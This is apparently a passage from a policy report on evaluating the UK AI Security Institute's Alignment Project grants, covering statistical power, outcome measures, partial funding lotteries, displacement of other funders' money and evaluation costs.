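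The second round has not happened. In February the institute said applications would open in the summer, and UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* still gave that date in March. By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* said the institute was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to run other academic grant programmes.

The institute gives no reason, but several people behind the programme have left. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, announced in *Reflections on AISI* that he was moving back to California for family reasons and would start a nonprofit while continuing to advise the institute. Other members of the alignment team, which ran the Alignment Project, founded the nonprofit, Resolution, with him, and it does its own alignment research. Their departure makes it urgent to save the first round's records, since the people who remember why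 a panel preferred one proposal to another may soon be hard to reach.

### What the evaluation should ask

The evaluation could test whether a grant led shortlisted teams to do better alignment research over the three years after the funding decision than they would have done without one.

Besides money, award winners can get computing time and regular advice from one of the institute's researchers, so the evaluation would measure the effect of the whole package. Companies need a separate analysis because they may receive venture capital, where a funder buys part of the business, instead of a grant.

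Every shortlisted team, funded or not, worked with a researcher at the institute for about four weeks to improve its proposal. If that advice helped the 41 unfunded teams win money elsewhere or design better experiments, comparing them with the funded teams would understate the programme's benefit.

The gap between winners and unfunded teams could also overstate the grants' effect, because alignment is a small field and a winner may hire someone from an unfunded team on the same shortlist. The evaluator should therefore record where each new employee worked before.

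### Scores and data on the teams that missed out

Regression discontinuity, which compares applicants just above and below a cut-off, needs a score for every proposal, and the first round may not have produced one. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) lists five criteria, all of which proposals had to pass: relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's capacity to deliver. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* also allowed each funder to score proposals in its own way. A proposal that the government's reviewers ranked below the cut-off might therefore have won because a company wanted to fund it.

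For the first round, the evaluator should collect whatever scores exist, including those individual reviewers gave before they met, and find out which funder paid for each project. In later programmes, the institute should ask every reviewer for a score out of 100 and keep the original score even if the reviewer changes it after discussion.

The application forms contain much of the other information an evaluator needs. Applicants linked to their publication records, named their collaborators and listed up to five relevant pieces of earlier work. They also allowed the institute and its partners to process this data. That permission may not cover years of follow-up on unfunded teams, so the institute should ask the 41 for consent now and include the request in future application forms. Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund had no such consent from the applicants it narrowly rejected.

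Future application forms should also ask what the team will do if it doesn't win a grant, and reviewers should not see the answer. The institute's Challenge Fund, a separate scheme with grants of £50,000 to £200,000, asks for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding", according to UK AISI's *Grants*. This gives applicants a reason to say they would drop the project without a grant, but the evaluator can check what unsuccessful applicants did. If 80 percent of them said they would drop the project and only half of those did, we would know how far to trust similar answers, such as those of the Canadian AI chairs.

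### How large an effect could 101 teams reveal?

Power is the chance that a study will detect an effect that really exists. Evaluators usually aim for 80 percent and call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large no more than 5 percent of the time. The smallest true effect that meets both standards is the minimum detectable effect. For two groups, it is

(1.96 + 0.84) × √(1/60 + 1/41) = 0.57 standard deviations.

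The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent threshold and the 0.84 from the 80 percent power. The square root measures the uncertainty in the difference between the groups' averages, and it shrinks as the groups grow. A standard deviation measures how much teams typically differ from one another.

Suppose unfunded teams write an average of six alignment papers in three years, with a standard deviation of five. The study would usually detect an increase of almost three papers, or nearly 50 percent. Heyard and Hottenrott estimated a 21 percent increase for Swiss grants, which would be about 1.3 papers here. The study would have about a one-in-four chance of detecting an increase of that size.

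A small study can also overstate the grants' effect. With these numbers, an estimate has to reach about two papers to be statistically significant. If the true effect is 1.3 papers, every significant positive estimate will overstate it by more than half. An evaluator should therefore report the full margin of error, and readers should not take "no significant effect" to mean that the grants did nothing.

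These are the minimum detectable effects for several possible comparisons:

| Comparison | Funded teams | Unfunded teams | Minimum detectable effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole shortlist | 60 | 41 | 0.57 |
| Whole shortlist, if ten unfunded teams drop out | 60 | 31 | 0.62 |
| Lower-ranked winners and higher-ranked unfunded teams | 30 | 20 | 0.81 |
| Whole shortlist, adjusted for earlier output | 60 | 41 | 0.41 |
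| Two rounds of the same size | 120 | 82 | 0.40 |
| Five rounds of the same size | 300 | 205 | 0.25 |

The third row is the fairest comparison, because the panel presumably gave the strongest proposals the highest ranks, but it is also the least precise. The evaluator should use the whole shortlist for the main analysis and show the narrower comparison beside it. If the narrower comparison gives a much smaller estimate, the difference may come from the panel's preference for stronger proposals rather than from the grants.

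Adjusting for earlier output lets the evaluation detect smaller effects, because it accounts for some of the differences in how much teams would publish anyway. If earlier and later output have a correlation of 0.7, the adjustment multiplies the minimum detectable effect by √(1 − 0.7²), or 0.71. This is almost as good as running a second round, and it needs only publication records from before the competition. The gain will be smaller for researchers who are new to alignment, because their earlier work predicts their later output less well.

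The institute could also combine the Alignment Project with the Challenge Fund and its 20 Systemic Safety Grants, which cover AI's wider risks to society, in one evaluation. If the institute recorded scores and outcomes in the same way for every programme, an evaluator could compare winners with near-misses within each one and then average the results. That would estimate the average effect of the institute's grants, though a £50,000 grant and a £1 million grant probably have quite different effects.

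### Outcomes that are hard to pad

The evaluator should publish the list of outcomes before the first results arrive and name one as the main outcome. Testing four outcomes with a simple correction for chance findings would raise the minimum detectable effect for each from 0.57 to 0.68 standard deviations.

The number of papers would be a bad main outcome. AI has made papers easier to produce, and some alignment researchers are now trying to automate much of their work. Resolution's founders write that a central problem for automated research is telling apparent progress from real progress, and an evaluator who counts papers has the same problem.

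Blind expert ratings would be better. Three years after the decision, each of the 101 teams would submit its two best pieces of work, so a team could not improve its rating by writing more weak papers. The evaluator would remove names and funding acknowledgements, and three specialists would rate each piece. No specialist should have advised a team or have a stake in a grant.

Some raters will recognise the work anyway, so the evaluator should ask them to guess whether each team had a grant. If they guess much better than chance, the evaluator should report the ratings from those who could not tell which teams had grants.

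Experts also disagree with one another, which makes differences in quality harder to detect. Suppose 30 percent of the variation in one expert's ratings reflects real differences in quality. For the average of three experts' ratings, that share rises to 56 percent, and the smallest detectable difference in quality is 0.57 ÷ √0.56, or 0.76 standard deviations. With six experts, the smallest detectable difference falls to 0.67. Agreement may be especially low here because the winning projects cover mathematics, economics and cognitive science, so raters should compare work only within a field.

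Use by AI developers is closer to the programme's purpose. The evaluator could ask companies which methods they had used to train, test or monitor a model, and require a document or a named engineer to confirm each case. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft helped pay for the programme, so their staff are more likely to hear about funded work than about equally good unfunded work. The evaluator should therefore count use by companies outside the coalition separately. Too few methods may reach a product within three years for a statistical result, so the evaluator may have only case studies.

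To check whether the results are right, the evaluator could pay independent researchers to try to replicate the main finding of 30 randomly chosen pieces of work, half from each group. For theoretical work, they would check the proof. A correct finding can still be unimportant, so replication works best alongside the ratings.

The last outcome to measure is whether the grants bring people into alignment research and keep them there. The institute invited applications from researchers who had never considered alignment, and a grant that brings a good mathematician into the field for 20 years could matter more than anything she writes in the first two. The evaluator should follow every named team member, along with students and postdocs hired later, and record who still spends at least half their time on alignment after three and five years. If 40 percent of the unfunded lead researchers were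 still in the field, the study would usually detect an effect only if the figure for winners was about 68 percent or higher.

Publication records can show whether a lead researcher is still active even if she ignores the evaluator's emails. For everything else, the evaluator needs answers from teams that received no grant. Paying each unfunded team £500 a year to respond would cost about £20,000 a year and would probably be worth it.

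### Drawing lots between proposals of similar quality

Even if the evaluator adjusts carefully for earlier output, the panel may have seen something in the winners that no database records. A partial lottery would remove this problem for some of the proposals, for example in a future round that again has 101 shortlisted proposals and money for 60.

1. The panel scores every proposal, and funds the 40 that are clearly strongest.
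2. It rejects the 21 that are clearly weakest.
3. It puts the 40 in between, which it cannot confidently rank, into a draw for the remaining 20 grants.
4. The evaluator compares the 20 that won the draw with the 20 that lost.

Because a lottery decides who is in each group of 20, any systematic difference in the groups' later work comes from the grants. But the smallest effect this comparison could reliably detect is 0.89 standard deviations, much larger than for the whole shortlist. Lowering that to 0.40 would require pooling about five rounds. A single-round lottery would therefore mainly serve as a check on the larger, less fair comparison.

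Several funders have used such draws. The Health Research Council of New Zealand has used one since 2013 for its Explorer Grants, which support unconventional ideas. The Volkswagen Foundation in Germany began a trial in 2017. The Swiss National Science Foundation has drawn lots since 2021 when its panels cannot choose between proposals, and the British Academy introduced a draw for its small grants in 2022. These funders mostly wanted to save reviewers' time or reduce bias, but the draws also create good comparison groups.

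Reviewers can sometimes tell which proposals are better, and those proposals should not enter the draw. For the rest, drawing lots would lose little research output even if reviewers could have chosen somewhat better. If the panel could have picked 20 projects from the middle group that would produce 5 percent more than the average, drawing lots would lose the equivalent of one grant out of 60. The NIH evidence that scores do little to distinguish between funded proposals of similar rank also suggests a modest loss, although nobody has tested this for alignment research.

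A more serious worry is that a draw would leave good projects without money when AI safety is urgent. But the panel would have to reject 41 proposals anyway, and the draw would fund the same number of projects. Delaying one or two slightly better projects is reasonable if knowing what the grants achieve helps the institute spend its next £27 million better.

Companies and foundations that want to choose the projects they fund could do so before the draw, so that the draw allocates only public money. If one of them later funds a team that lost, the evaluator should still count that team among the losers and correct for the smaller difference in funding between winners and losers. Removing the team would bias the comparison, because donors would pick the most promising losers.

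Some researchers might also find a draw insulting, or fear that colleagues will think less of a grant won by luck. *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (2020), a survey of applicants to the New Zealand council, found 63 percent in favour of a lottery for Explorer Grants and 25 percent against. Only 40 percent favoured one for other kinds of grant, so the institute would do better to start with a small scheme such as the Challenge Fund. It need not tell anyone which winners were chosen by draw.

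### Did public money replace other money?

Unfunded teams can seek support elsewhere. For example, the AI company Thinking Machines offers safety researchers up to $50,000 in computing credits (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). The Alignment Project requires applicants to declare other funding, so the evaluator can start from those declarations and ask all 101 teams each year what they received and from whom.

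It is harder to find out what other funders would have done. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reports that Open Philanthropy, the field's largest philanthropic funder, had supported about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in the year before the launch. That is roughly £9 million, or a third of the Alignment Project's total, so the project could easily have changed a foundation's plans.

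Suppose a foundation planned to spend £9 million on alignment in 2026, but spent only £6 million because the government had funded several teams it was going to support. The public money then displaced £3 million of the foundation's spending. If the foundation had instead given that £3 million to other alignment teams, the field would have lost nothing, and the extra research would have come from teams outside the 101 that won government grants. The evaluator therefore has to look at the foundation's whole alignment budget as well as its grants to those 101 teams.

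To judge whether the programme added money to the field, the evaluator should compare the budget with the foundation's plans from before July 2025, if the foundation will share them. The previous year's budget is a weaker baseline because money for AI safety has been growing anyway. The evaluator should also ask the coalition's members what they would otherwise have done with their contributions. OpenAI might have given its £5.6 million to alignment researchers directly, in which case the programme changed who chose the projects but not how much the field received.

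For future programmes, each funder could record its planned alignment budget and the applicants it expects to support before it sees the shortlist. A third party could keep these documents sealed until the awards are final. Funders would have little reason to distort their plans if they knew the evaluator would later compare them with grant records.

New funding can also draw researchers away from other work. Resolution hopes to raise $100 million to $150 million at first and employ 40 to 80 people within two years. Its founders acknowledge that the field is short of experienced researchers and that Resolution may worsen the shortage by recruiting the same people as everyone else. The Alignment Project's grant winners are hiring from the same pool.

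### What the government plans to do

In its first evaluation strategy, the institute's parent department (DSIT, 2025) acknowledges the problems of selection, small samples, slow results and shared credit for discoveries. It says it will register all its evaluations publicly and publish the reports promptly. It expects to spend about 1 to 10 percent of a programme's budget on evaluation, with a lower share for expensive programmes. For a £27 million programme, the evaluation budget would be between about £270,000 and £2.7 million.

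The strategy has little guidance on keeping records of unsuccessful applicants, which takes almost no effort at the time but is very hard to do later. It requires an outside steering group for programmes worth more than £40 million that go through the department's investment committee. The Alignment Project is below that threshold, but it would benefit from such a group because several of its funders could gain from a favourable result.

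The department has also commissioned an evaluation of the whole institute. Ipsos, a research company, won the contract, which was worth £374,532 and ran from September 2024 to March 2026, according to the government's procurement site (Contracts Finder, 2024). Ipsos first had to propose several designs with prices and then carry out the one the department chose. DSIT expected findings on the institute's development and early influence by early 2026, but does not appear to have published them.

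That evaluation covers the institute's first two years, which ended in November 2025, when the institute was still choosing the grant winners. It could examine how well the competition was designed, but it came too early to measure what the grants achieved. The department would need a new contract to measure their results.

Other contracts suggest what this might cost. Contracts Finder (2025) lists an evaluation of the government's £250 million programme of AI supercomputers at £265,224. That is about 0.1 percent of the programme's budget, far below the department's usual range. A five-year evaluation of a British research council's AI investments costs £499,000, according to UKRI (2025), which oversees the council.

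Following the Alignment Project's shortlist for three years would cost about the same. Three ratings for each of 202 pieces of work would cost about £121,000, assuming £200 per rating. Thirty replications at £5,000 each would cost £150,000, staff at £50,000 a year for four years £200,000, and payments to unfunded teams about £62,000. The total is roughly £530,000, or 2 percent of £27 million.

The table uses the same assumed prices. It measures the time to the first answer starting from the February 2026 awards and assumes the institute will make its next large set of awards in 2027.

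| Design | What it would show | Rough cost | First answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final reports from the 60 winners | Whether teams did what they had promised, but not what they would have done anyway | £50,000 | 2027 |
| Survey of all 101 shortlisted teams | How many unfunded projects went ahead, and who paid for them | £75,000 | 2027 |
| Tracing other funders' plans and grants | How much of the £27 million was new money for alignment | £75,000 | 2027 |
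| Funded against unfunded teams, first round | Effects of about 0.4 to 0.6 standard deviations or more, possibly too high because the panel chose the best | £530,000 | 2029 |
| The same comparison over two rounds | Effects of about 0.4 standard deviations or more before adjusting for earlier output, with the same possible bias | £900,000 | 2030 |
| Partial lottery in one future round | A fair estimate for middle-ranked proposals, but only if the effect is very large | £380,000, or less if it shares data with another design | 2030 |
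| Partial lotteries in five yearly rounds | A fair estimate for middle-ranked proposals, for effects of about 0.4 standard deviations or more | £1.5 million | 2034 |
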